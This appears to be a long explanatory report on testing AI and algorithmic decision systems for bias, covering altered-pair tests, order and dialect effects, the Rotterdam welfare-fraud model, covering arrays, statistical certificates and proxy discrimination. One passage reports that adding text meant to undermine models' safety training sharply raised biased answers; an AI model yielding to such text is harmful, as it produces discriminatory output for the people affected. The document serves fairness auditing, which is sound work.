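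The remedy can fail because filling in the form also takes judgment, and the rubric can turn a small change in one label into a different decision. Suppose a loan applicant has a stable job and average debts. If the model labels the applicant's credit "good", the score is 3 and the program approves the loan. If a change of wording leads the model to write "fair" instead, the score is 1 and the program refuses the loan. A model that made the whole decision itself might have approved both versions.

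This seems to have happened in university admissions. When the models made the decisions themselves, framing changed none of them. With extraction and a rubric, framing changed 16.3% of decisions and prestige changed 12.2%. The admissions form included fields such as how well the applicant fitted the programme, which the application's tone could easily affect. In hiring, by contrast, the remedy eliminated every flip.

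Basu and Chakraborty found five remaining flips for Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rewrote the extraction instructions and repeated the test. Four flips remained in 300 pairs. One fewer flip is very little evidence that the repair worked, although they present this as a working cycle of detection and repair.

Housing benefit suits the approach better than admissions, because the form can record rent and wages in pounds and the program can apply the statutory formula. The tester should compare the extracted facts as well as the awards. If the model extracts Marsh's wages correctly but records slightly higher wages for Amina Yusuf, who earns the same, both women might fall on the same side of an income limit, and a test of eligibility alone would miss the error. Fields such as "good reason for a late claim" need closer attention.

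### Experiments with the order of evidence

The most relevant experiment on order is in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), which used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations then read the facts and one argument from each side and chose a winner. Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and had the configurations choose again.

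The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the configuration. For the large commercial models, the range was 11% to 18%. Three configurations significantly favoured the party that came first, five favoured the party that came second, and the other twelve showed no significant preference. Most of the models would therefore have looked fair in a test that checked only how often the first party won.

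To check whether these changes were just general instability, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its usual answer to a case when it saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two independent runs would then disagree at most about 6% of the time, compared with 18% after the reversal, so order probably did matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree 8% to 15% of the time. Its 11% after the reversal falls within that range and isn't clear evidence of an order effect. A better control would have repeated the same arguments in the same order.

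These cases were also hard enough to divide experienced judges, so routine benefit claims should produce fewer flips.

In medical diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports that reordering the evidence changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of final outcomes. Some models gave a diagnosis before they had seen all the evidence, so a new order could also change which evidence they saw. When paired runs of the same model had received the same evidence by a set point, their outcomes differed in only 6.2% to 20.6% of pairs for all but one model. The higher range is still relevant to any agency whose system reads documents one at a time and stops when it has enough to decide.

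Finding a single fact is easier than weighing evidence, and newer models do it well. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document that answered a question in five different positions among 19 irrelevant ones. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, the gap was 6.8 points. In an earlier study, the older GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. The accuracy of models that reason at length before answering varied even less with position.

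This is good news for agencies with long files, though DeepSeek-V4's gap was 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic, which matters for immigration files that contain foreign documents. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. A tester could check a benefits system in the same way by moving the letter about Marsh's hours from the front of a long file to the middle and then the end, recording the award each time. Trying every possible order would take far too many runs.

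### Why position matters

Most language models use causal masking, which means they represent each token using only that token and the ones before it. A sentence on the first page can therefore influence how the model represents every later page, which is much more text than a sentence on the last page can influence.

The effect accumulates because a model processes the text in many layers. In the second layer, the later pages already carry information from the first page, and they pass it on again. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for a simplified model:

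$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Here $x$ is a position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, $H$ is the number of layers, and $\rho_H(x)$ is the influence of that position relative to an even spread. With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With two layers, the influence is about 2.3 at one-tenth of the way through the text, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.1 at nine-tenths.

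The formula leaves out two features of real models. Residual connections carry each token's representation forward from one layer to the next. Positional encoding marks each token's position, and *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains that it can make nearby text count for more than distant text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that these features and causal masking together often produce a U-shaped pattern, with more influence at the start and end than in the middle. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. However, the design creates only a tendency, and the small gaps in the best models suggest that training and longer reasoning can largely overcome it.

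A separate problem arises if a search tool selects passages from the file and the language model receives only those. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes a test that put the same sentence of evidence at the beginning or the end of a document. The search tools scored the document higher when the sentence came first. If Marsh's employer mentions the cut in hours only in the last line of a long letter, the language model may never receive that line.

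Reorganising a case file may reduce order effects, but testing this requires a control. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the order of the text shifted two models' judgments by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. Adding sham text as a control cut these shifts to 16.0 and 11.7 points. Without such a control, an agency testing a new case summary might credit the summary's structure with an improvement that almost any extra text would have produced.

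### The order of papers and the order of events

A test that reorders the documents in a case file must not change the order of events. Under a British statute of 2004, for example, officials must treat an asylum claim made only after arrest by immigration officers as damaging to the claimant's credibility, unless the claimant had no reasonable chance to claim earlier or the claim rests on later events. The dates of the arrest and the claim are therefore relevant, but the order of the arrest record and the claim form in the file is not.

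This distinction depends on the documents having dates. If a file contains two undated letters from an employer, one announcing a cut in hours and one restoring them, their order may be the only clue to which applies now. The tester should keep the letters in their original order or date both in every version. The tester should also correct phrases such as "the letter above" after moving a document. In a dispute, a reply must follow the argument it answers. Suttle and Lillis avoided this problem because each side's argument stood on its own.

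### Spelling, fluency and dialect

Applicants who write poor English may receive worse decisions even when their facts are the same. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,500 invented loan applications. They had another language model suggest details that might affect the decisions, then made paired versions of each application. Signs of English proficiency raised the approval rate by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points in three models, and a formal tone raised it by 3.3 to 4.4 points in two. These factors appeared as reasons in the models' explanations for at most 30% of the decisions that changed, so an official who read only the explanations would usually have missed them.

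A tester can change several aspects of fluency separately. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated Chinese users' requests for help with writing into English of varying quality, and gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 models. The models' answers rarely reproduced spelling mistakes, but did reproduce weak organisation and vocabulary. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's English, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

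These effects are modest, and some of the poorer translations may have lost part of the meaning. Still, the effects suggest that correcting a claimant's spelling before a model summarises the letter would not remove the disadvantage. Other research found effects from even smaller changes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, stray spaces and uncertain or colourful language to patients' messages. According to MIT News, Gourabathina had earlier been surprised that extra white space alone could meaningfully change a model's responses.

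*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) provides direct evidence on benefits. The researchers added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. Some questions gave all the facts needed to decide whether the user qualified for an American government benefit. Gender was irrelevant to the rules, but both models tested, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified.

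The experiment doesn't show that style alone caused the difference, because the conversations also differed in subject and some people may have stated their gender outright. With thousands of conversations, a statistically significant difference may also be too small to change many answers. But the result gives reason for concern to any agency whose chatbot answers eligibility questions after a long conversation.

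Studies of dialect control more tightly for content. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English, and versions with the same meaning in standard American English, for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the vernacular versions worse, and the gap generally grew when they were given both versions together. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models also associated African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing.

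Neither experiment measured official decisions, but the side-by-side result is a reason to test a system the way an agency will use it. If the system ranks applicants for social housing against one another, testing each application separately could underestimate the bias.

Fluency is sometimes legally relevant. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) compares how people and older GPT models chose between immigrants. "Broken English" lowered an immigrant's chances with both, but the estimated effect was −0.33 for people, −2.34 for GPT-3.5 and −1.87 for GPT-4. These figures overstate the contrast, because the models also reacted more strongly to education. Relative to the advantage of a graduate degree, the penalty was still two to three times as large for the models as for people.

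Where a rule does require English, as for naturalisation, the relevant evidence is a language test result or a qualification, not the spelling in the covering letter. A tester can therefore keep the certificate the same and vary the spelling in the letter.

### Hesitant and persuasive wording

Hesitation is harder to classify because only some of it weakens the evidence. "I think my hours fell in March" is weaker evidence than "My hours fell in March", and an official may reasonably ask for proof. "Sorry to bother you, but my hours fell in March" is as definite as the plain statement. A test that added both kinds of hesitation would mix a relevant change with an irrelevant one. When Yang and colleagues repeated the MedPerturb experiment with matched paraphrases, making patients sound hesitant had no clear effect of its own.

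In asylum cases, American law allows officials to consider an applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness" when they assess credibility. Vague answers can therefore count against an applicant, although trauma or a poor interpreter may explain them. A tester who makes the account vaguer has changed the evidence. To test whether fluency affects the result, it is safer to correct the grammar while keeping every detail and expression of doubt.

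Persuasive writing raises a similar problem because officials have to consider arguments. Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker whom either side could persuade, but who does not simply side with the more skilful advocate. Across their 20 configurations, the stronger of two advocates won 58% to 70% of the time on average, and the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of trials.

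Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a good lawyer finds points that others miss. To see how much, Suttle and Lillis had a model argue against itself and gave only one side the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, but only one of the differences was statistically significant. The content of the arguments therefore mattered, though apparently not much. To isolate style, a tester should give both sides the same legal points and evidence.

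## How many combinations would have to be tested?

The tests described so far mostly change one detail at a time. Real claimants usually differ in many details, and a system may react to a combination of them in a way that changing each one alone would not reveal. Journalists faced this problem when they tested a model that the city of Rotterdam had used to look for welfare fraud.

### The Rotterdam experiment

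From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom and the magazine WIRED obtained the model. The reporters sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city also handed over the model file when faced with possible court action. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally left it in the source code of a page of charts.

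The model took 315 inputs about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, number of children, knowledge of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees. Each tree made up to nine checks, such as whether the person was a woman, and the result of each check determined the next. Each tree produced a number, and the model combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score, referred the top tenth for investigation, and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year. Some people only had to show bank statements, while others had their laundry searched at home by investigators.

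To isolate the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the whole training dataset. The reporters made everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, left the rest of each record unchanged, and scored both copies with the model. The dataset contained 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023), so the test compared more than 12,000 pairs of records. The reporters also compared the real men in the data with the real women, as a conventional audit would. They repeated both comparisons for the other inputs.

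| Characteristic | Comparing people who differ in it | Changing it in every record |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09, with one child |
| Not having met the Dutch language requirement | Flagged almost twice as often | Flagged more than 1.5 times as often as people who met it 720 days earlier |

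When only gender changed, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Directly comparing the women and men in the data understated the effect of gender by about half, because the women differed from the men in other ways that lowered their scores. The reporters suggest that one of these differences may have been better Dutch. In an artificial dataset they built to resemble the real one, the direct comparison showed the model flagging men slightly more often, although changing a record from male to female clearly raised the score.

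The plain comparison between groups overstated the effect of parenthood, because most of parents' over-representation came from circumstances that often accompany having children, such as a past relationship. An agency that relied on group comparisons would have worried too much about parenthood and too little about gender.

About 20 inputs dealt with language, which can stand in for ethnic origin. When the reporters changed the inputs that measure Dutch proficiency together, the model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. Age had the largest effect of any single characteristic, as changing it could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

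### Combined profiles

The reporters could not try every combination of inputs, so they built a few profiles from characteristics that had raised scores individually and from the lives of people they had interviewed. The model flagged mothers with money problems almost three times as often as men with the opposite characteristics. In the most extreme comparison, the reporters changed everyone in one copy of the data to a migrant mother and everyone in the other to a single Dutch man. The model flagged the migrant mothers more than five times as often. Over 26% of them scored above the threshold, and nearly 50% did with a lower threshold, closer to the one that probably applied in the city.

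The separate effects are large enough to explain this result without an extra effect specific to migrant mothers. Multiplying the figure for struggling mothers by the one for poor Dutch gives more than six, although the profiles don't match exactly. Gender and parenthood hardly interacted. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and by 0.022 for people without.

The comparison is also not strictly an altered pair, because the migrant profile included shared housing. Dutch law reduces the benefit of adults who share a home, so an official may have a good reason to check who lives there. The gender test is much cleaner evidence of reliance on an excluded attribute, but the combined profiles are better evidence of what happened to people, since real people had several of these disadvantages at once.

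Lighthouse Reports admits several limits. The reporters did not know who in the data had committed fraud, so they could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men. The data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. It included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. The city also retrained the model every year, so earlier versions may have behaved differently.

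Changing records wholesale also created some impossible or very unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. To limit this, the reporters found more than 130 rules linking one input to another, for example that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked inputs together. But these rules catch only contradictions, so a record can satisfy all of them and still describe an unlikely person. Testers can learn little about how a model treats real claimants from its scores for people it would never be used to assess.

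Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city's code contained a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

### The arithmetic

If each of the 315 inputs were a yes-or-no field, the number of possible profiles would be

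$$2^{315} \approx 7 \times 10^{94}$$

A computer that scored a billion profiles a second would need about 2 × 10⁷⁸ years to score them all. The real number of profiles is different, since some inputs have many values (the language field alone has 265 codes) and the linking rules exclude many combinations. For example, nine yes-or-no fields record the district of residence, and only nine of their 512 combinations describe a person who lives in exactly one district. Even after such corrections, there are too many profiles to test them all.

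Small combinations are much more manageable. The number of pairs and triples of fields is

$$\binom{315}{2} = 49{,}455 \qquad \binom{315}{3} = 5{,}159{,}805$$

Each pair of yes-or-no fields has four combinations of values. To test them all by the Rotterdam method, a tester would make 197,820 copies of the dataset and compute about 2.5 billion scores. At a million scores a second, this would take about 42 minutes, and testing every triple of fields would take six days. With a language model that cost one cent per file, the pairs alone would cost $25 million.

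The order of the documents adds more combinations, since ten documents can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. If the tester only wants every document to appear in every position, ten runs are enough, moving the first document to the back each time. Two runs, one in the original order and one in reverse, are enough to put every document both before and after every other.

Free text allows far more combinations. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

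### Covering arrays

A covering array is a compact set of tests in which every combination of values of any two factors appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three factors, or more. A covering array saves work because each test covers many pairs at once. Suppose a tester wants to try two values for each of four irrelevant details in Helen Marsh's housing benefit file: her name, her street (within the same rental market area), the wording of her letter, and the order of the documents. Testing every combination would take 16 versions of the file, but five are enough to cover every pair of values.

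| Version | Name | Street | Wording | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marsh | Original | Original | Original |
| 2 | Yusuf | New | Clumsy | Original |
| 3 | Yusuf | New | Original | Reversed |
| 4 | Yusuf | Original | Clumsy | Reversed |
| 5 | Marsh | New | Clumsy | Reversed |

For any two columns, all four combinations of their values appear in at least one version. For name and wording, version 1 has Marsh with the original wording, versions 2 and 4 have Yusuf with clumsy wording, version 3 has Yusuf with the original wording, and version 5 has Marsh with clumsy wording. None of the four details is relevant, so the award should be £95 in every version.

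If only version 2 produces a different award, the tester knows that something is wrong but not which change caused it. Undoing the changes one at a time will usually reveal the cause. The tests will miss some faults entirely. For example, a system that held a claim only when the name was Yusuf and the street and wording were both original would pass all five tests, because no version combines those three details.

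The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of ten yes-or-no settings, for which 12 tests cover every pair, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Even fewer will do. By a theorem from 1973, $N$ tests can cover all pairs among as many as

$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

yes-or-no factors. Six tests are therefore enough for ten factors, and 12 tests are enough for 315.

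Twelve tests would be too few for the Rotterdam model in practice. The rules linking the inputs would rule out many of the combinations in the array, so the tester would need more tests to cover the remaining pairs. Inputs with more values also increase the number, because two inputs with five values each have 25 combinations. Grouping numerical values into bands keeps the array small, but Lighthouse Reports decided against it. A decision tree splits data at exact values, so two people in the same band may fall on opposite sides of a split.

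Most of the 315 inputs are also facts the city could arguably consider, so the score may legitimately change when they do. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a method that avoids this problem by using the array to vary the ordinary facts and produce a diverse set of people, then changing only the protected attribute of each one. In Rotterdam, the tester would score each person in the array once as a man and once as a woman.

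### Why small combinations are often enough in ordinary software

Covering arrays rely on a pattern in software failures that NIST, the American standards institute, calls the interaction rule. One or two factors caused most of the failures it examined, and larger combinations caused progressively fewer. In one NASA database application, 67% of the failures needed only a single value to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% at most three. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, none, or almost none, of the failures in thousands of reports needed more than six factors.

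Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo write in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if combinations of at most $n$ factors can trigger every fault, then testing all combinations of $n$ factors is effectively as good as testing everything, provided the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Nobody can know beforehand that $n$ is large enough for a new program, so the evidence from old programs makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

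A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research suggests why the rule holds. In 7,685 "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software, the number of conditions per statement followed a pattern similar to the number of factors per fault. People rarely write conditions with seven parts. The similarity makes sense because a special case for tenants under 25 in shared housing, for example, combines two factors, and an error in that line will appear only when both are present.

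### Why learned models may be different

A training program, not a programmer, chose the conditions in Rotterdam's model. A single tree could combine as many as nine conditions, and the model added up 500 trees, so almost any two inputs could affect the result at the same time. Language models are even less like a list of conditions. If the interaction rule comes from programmers' habits, there is little reason to expect it to hold for either kind of model.

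Score thresholds cause another difficulty, even when the factors don't interact. Suppose a system refers claims that score 0.60 or more, and each of ten excluded details adds 0.01 to the score. A claim that starts at 0.52 is referred only when at least eight of the details are present. A tester who recorded only referrals would see no flips after trying every combination of up to seven changes, while one who recorded scores would see each detail's effect by changing that detail alone. Access to raw scores is therefore more useful than a larger covering array, at least when small effects accumulate like this, as they seem to have done for Rotterdam's migrant mothers.

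Researchers have used covering arrays on learned models anyway. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that coverage of combinations can help select test sets that are difficult for a model. But *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes that small combinations cause most failures, and that earlier uses in deep learning aimed at diverse tests, not at predicting how several changes together affect a model. Diversity is a good enough reason to use a covering array, but it does not justify treating a result with no failures as if nearly every combination had been tested.

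In *HInter*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct evidence on language models. They replaced words indicating race, gender or body type in film reviews and four kinds of legal text, first one attribute at a time and then two together. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double edits changed the answer, compared with 9.33% of the single edits. In 16.62% of the cases where a double edit changed the answer, neither single edit had done so.

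One of these hidden cases was a film review that GPT-3.5 had classified as negative. Changing "British" moviegoers to "Pakistani" left the classification negative, as did changing "people" to "trans women", but making both changes together turned it positive.

The share of hidden cases suggests that testing attributes individually would have caught about five-sixths of these failures. That estimate is uncertain because Souani and colleagues counted any changed answer as bias, and changing two attributes replaces more words than changing one, which by itself makes a language model more likely to change its answer. Some tasks had 100 possible labels, so a changed answer could mean only that the model filed a European regulation under a closely related subject.

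The task closest to an official decision was predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state had violated. GPT-3.5's answer changed after 59% of the double edits, compared with between 4% and 5% for four smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the gap between it and the smaller models shows that one system's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

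The study also shows how hard it is to produce valid combinations automatically. A program compared the grammar of each edited text with the original's and rejected 129 million of 132 million edits. Without this check, more than 90% of the apparent failures among the smaller models would have come from the rejected texts. An edit that passes may still change the legal facts. For example, replacing "British" with "Pakistani" keeps the sentence grammatical but can change whether the applicant qualifies for a British passport. For case files, somebody who knows the law would have to approve the combinations, and that limits their number long before computing costs do.

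### Searching for failures

A tester can also use the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (2024) lists random sampling, global and local search, and symbolic execution as ways to generate fairness tests. A global search tries widely different files, and a local search then tries files similar to the promising ones.

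The claim in the earlier example scored 0.48 under the name Marsh and 0.52 under the name Yusuf, a gap of 0.04. The tester makes the same change to a permitted fact in both files, such as the length of the tenancy, and scores them again. If the gap grows, say to 0.06, the tester keeps the change, and if it shrinks, the tester undoes it. The tester then tries another change. After dozens of rounds, the gap may have reached 0.15 for a kind of tenant that nobody had thought of testing.

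A tester who can see inside a neural network can calculate which small changes would increase the gap most. This doesn't work for decision trees, because their output stays the same until an input crosses a split. But a tester who can read the splits needs to try only one value on each side of each split, which greatly reduces the number of tests for an input such as age.

Symbolic execution and related methods treat the program as a set of logical conditions. A solver then looks for two files that differ only in the protected attribute and receive different results. Proving that no such pair exists covers every combination, which sampling cannot do. *Fairness Testing* describes tools that combine such solvers with covering arrays to find more discriminatory cases. An exact answer is conceivable for a model with a few hundred decision trees, but current methods do not scale to large language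 models. They also need access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial developers often keep secret.

When the system being tested is a language model, a second model can conduct the search. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) uses a tester model that reads the previous question and answer, then rewrites the question to make a biased answer more likely. It stops when it gets a biased answer or after five attempts. The researchers kept only the 262 questions that succeeded. This is a sensible way to collect difficult questions, but the rewriting instructions allow the tester to ask directly about differences between groups. A similar change to a case file would alter the matter to be decided. A search on pairs of case files therefore has to restrict the tester to edits that leave both files legally equivalent.

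The results of a search also don't show how common a failure is. The researchers selected those 262 questions because each one produced a biased answer. The reporters arrived at Rotterdam's migrant mother in a similar way, by combining characteristics that they already knew raised the score. Her fivefold risk is close to the worst they could find and shouldn't be read as typical. Their approach could also have missed characteristics that are harmful only in combination.

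### What zero failures show

To estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, a tester needs a random sample of ordinary files. Suppose that the true flip rate is $p$ and that the tester runs $n$ independent altered pairs. The chance of seeing no flips at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

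The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true flip rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious version that allows 2.5% for error in each direction and gives about 3.7/n.

| Pairs tested without a flip | 95% upper bound on the flip rate | Flips this allows in a million cases |
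|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 617 | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Rickman's study of London care records had 617 usable pairs. A test of that size that produced no flips couldn't distinguish a system that never changes a decision because of the excluded attribute from one that does so in about 4,800 cases in a million. An agency that decides a million claims a year might reasonably want a tighter bound.

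The bound requires independent pairs. Rickman's six length limits gave 3,702 pairs of summaries per model, but these are not independent, because the six pairs from one text will tend to succeed or fail together. The safe value for $n$ is the number of different texts.

The sample must also come from the files to which the bound will apply. If gender had never changed whether Rotterdam's model flagged anybody in its training data, the bound would have been about 0.02%. But it would have applied to a population like the training data, which had too few young people, and not to the city's actual recipients. For people under 27, the 52 available records would have supported a bound no lower than 5.6%. A test can therefore produce a low overall bound while showing very little about a small group.

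The files that Rickman had to exclude, such as those mentioning domestic violence, would also fall outside any such bound, as would every edit that the tester did not sample. If all 617 pairs changed the name Marsh to Yusuf, the result would not rule out that the system delays the claims of people called Daniel. Drawing the new names at random from a list of real claimants would help, but not much with rare faults. If a fault affected one pair in 500, a test with 617 pairs would still have a 29% chance of missing it.

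The formula does not apply to results from a covering array or a guided search, because those methods choose files deliberately rather than at random. It makes sense to run both a guided search and a random sample and report them separately, since the search can find the worst cases and the sample can be used to estimate an upper limit on how common failures are.

Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that, for a language model, a flip rate no higher than the model's ordinary noise is not evidence of fairness. A bound also applies only to the version tested, which may be replaced. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that one model changed during a 13-month audit while its name stayed the same.

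### Statistical certificates for language models

Researchers have recently begun turning such bounds into formal certificates. Chaudhary and colleagues take a set of questions that differ only in the demographic group they mention. A program adds the same randomly chosen opening text to each question, the language model answers, and a bias detector compares the answers. After repeating this 50 times with new openings, the method calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a set of answers is unbiased.

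The method was applied to nine language models, using 250 questions about professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. The best average result was a range of 0.93 to 1.0 for the pass rate. No model could do better with 50 samples, because even 50 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Several models reached this limit, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some of the tests, but 50 samples are too few to tell whether they were nearly perfect or merely good. The same calculation with 3,000 samples could have raised the lower end of the range to 0.999.

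Fifty samples were more than enough where models did badly. When the opening contained text meant to undermine a model's safety training, the average range for the profession questions was 0.44 to 0.67 for GPT-3.5 and 0.22 to 0.42 for a small model from Mistral. Both had given unbiased answers at least 99.5% of the time without added text. These models are now old, and an ordinary claimant would not attach such text to an application, but the contrast shows how much a certificate depends on the inputs it covers.

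Each certificate also covers one set of questions with varying openings. An agency would instead need a certificate that covers varying case files. It could get one if it can sample real files at random and make valid altered pairs from them.

The bias detector is another weak point. It agreed with people's judgments in 76% of cases, so a certificate bounds how often the detector reports bias, which may differ considerably from how often bias occurs. Testers can avoid this problem in a housing benefit system by comparing awards, because checking whether two amounts are equal takes no judgment. The problem remains for summaries of care needs or asylum interviews, and more samples will not solve it.

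Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, have since designed a programming language for such certificates. The user writes a short program specifying which inputs to draw and with what probabilities, and the software draws independent samples and calculates the bounds. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that isolated failures are inevitable when a model can receive so many inputs, so statistical guarantees are the strongest now attainable for deployed language models. A public agency could publish its program, which would let a claimant's lawyer see, for instance, that the certificate covered changes of name but not files in translation.

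These certificates cover a population of cases and don't tell a claimant about their own case. Nazeri and colleagues study a single case by fixing the input and asking how likely the model is to produce a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling works poorly when harmful answers are rare. In one of their examples, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced no harmful answers, so it could not show that the probability was above zero.

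Their method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. It steers the search towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities that the original model gives to the ones it finds. The total is a proven minimum for how often the model gives harmful answers, since any that the search missed could only increase it.

In principle, the same approach could establish a minimum probability that a system refuses Amina Yusuf's claim. The tester could run the otherwise identical Marsh file many times to find a maximum probability of refusal for Marsh. If Yusuf's minimum were higher than Marsh's maximum, this would show that the name changes the chance of refusal on that file. If refusals happen one time in 20, running both files repeatedly would work as well. The method is useful for much rarer refusals, but it needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations,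 so an agency could use it only on a model that it runs itself or whose developer provides this data.

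## Can a system pass every test and still act on an excluded factor?

Suppose an agency investigates every claimant who has not passed a language test. Of 1,000 claimants born abroad, 60% have not passed. Of 1,000 born in the country, 10% have not. The agency therefore investigates 600 people from the first group and 100 from the second.

A tester changes the birthplace field in all 2,000 files, and the result never changes, because the rule does not use that field. The flip rate is probably below 0.15%, by the formula for clean results. Changing other irrelevant details at the same time would not alter the result either, because the rule uses none of them. Yet six of every seven people under investigation were born abroad. Removing the birthplace field, as Amsterdam did with demographic inputs in a later welfare model, would not change that proportion.

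The language test is a proxy, a permitted or untested detail that carries information about an excluded attribute. Birthplace affects the test result, because people who grew up speaking another language are less likely to have passed, and the result affects whether someone is investigated. Birthplace has no direct effect on that decision.

Write $a$ for a person's birthplace, $m(a)$ for the test result they would have with that birthplace, and $f(a, m)$ for the decision. If the birthplace changes to $a'$, then

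$$\text{direct effect} = f(a', m(a)) - f(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{total effect} = f(a', m(a')) - f(a, m(a))$$

An altered pair keeps the test result the same, so it measures only the direct effect, which is zero for everybody here. The total effect averages 50 percentage points if birthplace causes the whole difference in test results. If the groups also differ in age or schooling, those factors may explain some of the difference.

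Whether the agency is acting on birthplace depends partly on how it came to use the rule. An official may have chosen the language test to catch foreigners. A model may have learned the rule from past investigations that concentrated on foreigners. Or people who have not passed the test may make more mistakes on their forms. The software could be identical in all three cases, so altered pairs can't distinguish them.

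### An audit system without a race field

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on taxpayers' race, so a tester would have no race field to change. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits of them. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

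The researchers, who included economists at the IRS and the Treasury, define disparate treatment as different audit rates for people who file identical returns and differ only in race, which is the kind of difference an altered pair is used to test for. They are confident that disparate treatment does not explain the main part of the gap, because computers selected most of the returns concerned without using race as an input. They could not rule it out for people with higher incomes, whose returns staff may help to select.

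To estimate race, they combined each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. In terms of odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{P(B \mid F,S,G)}{P(\bar{B} \mid F,S,G)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\bar{B})} \times \frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(F \mid \bar{B})} \times \frac{P(S \mid B)}{P(S \mid \bar{B})} \times \frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(G \mid \bar{B})}$$

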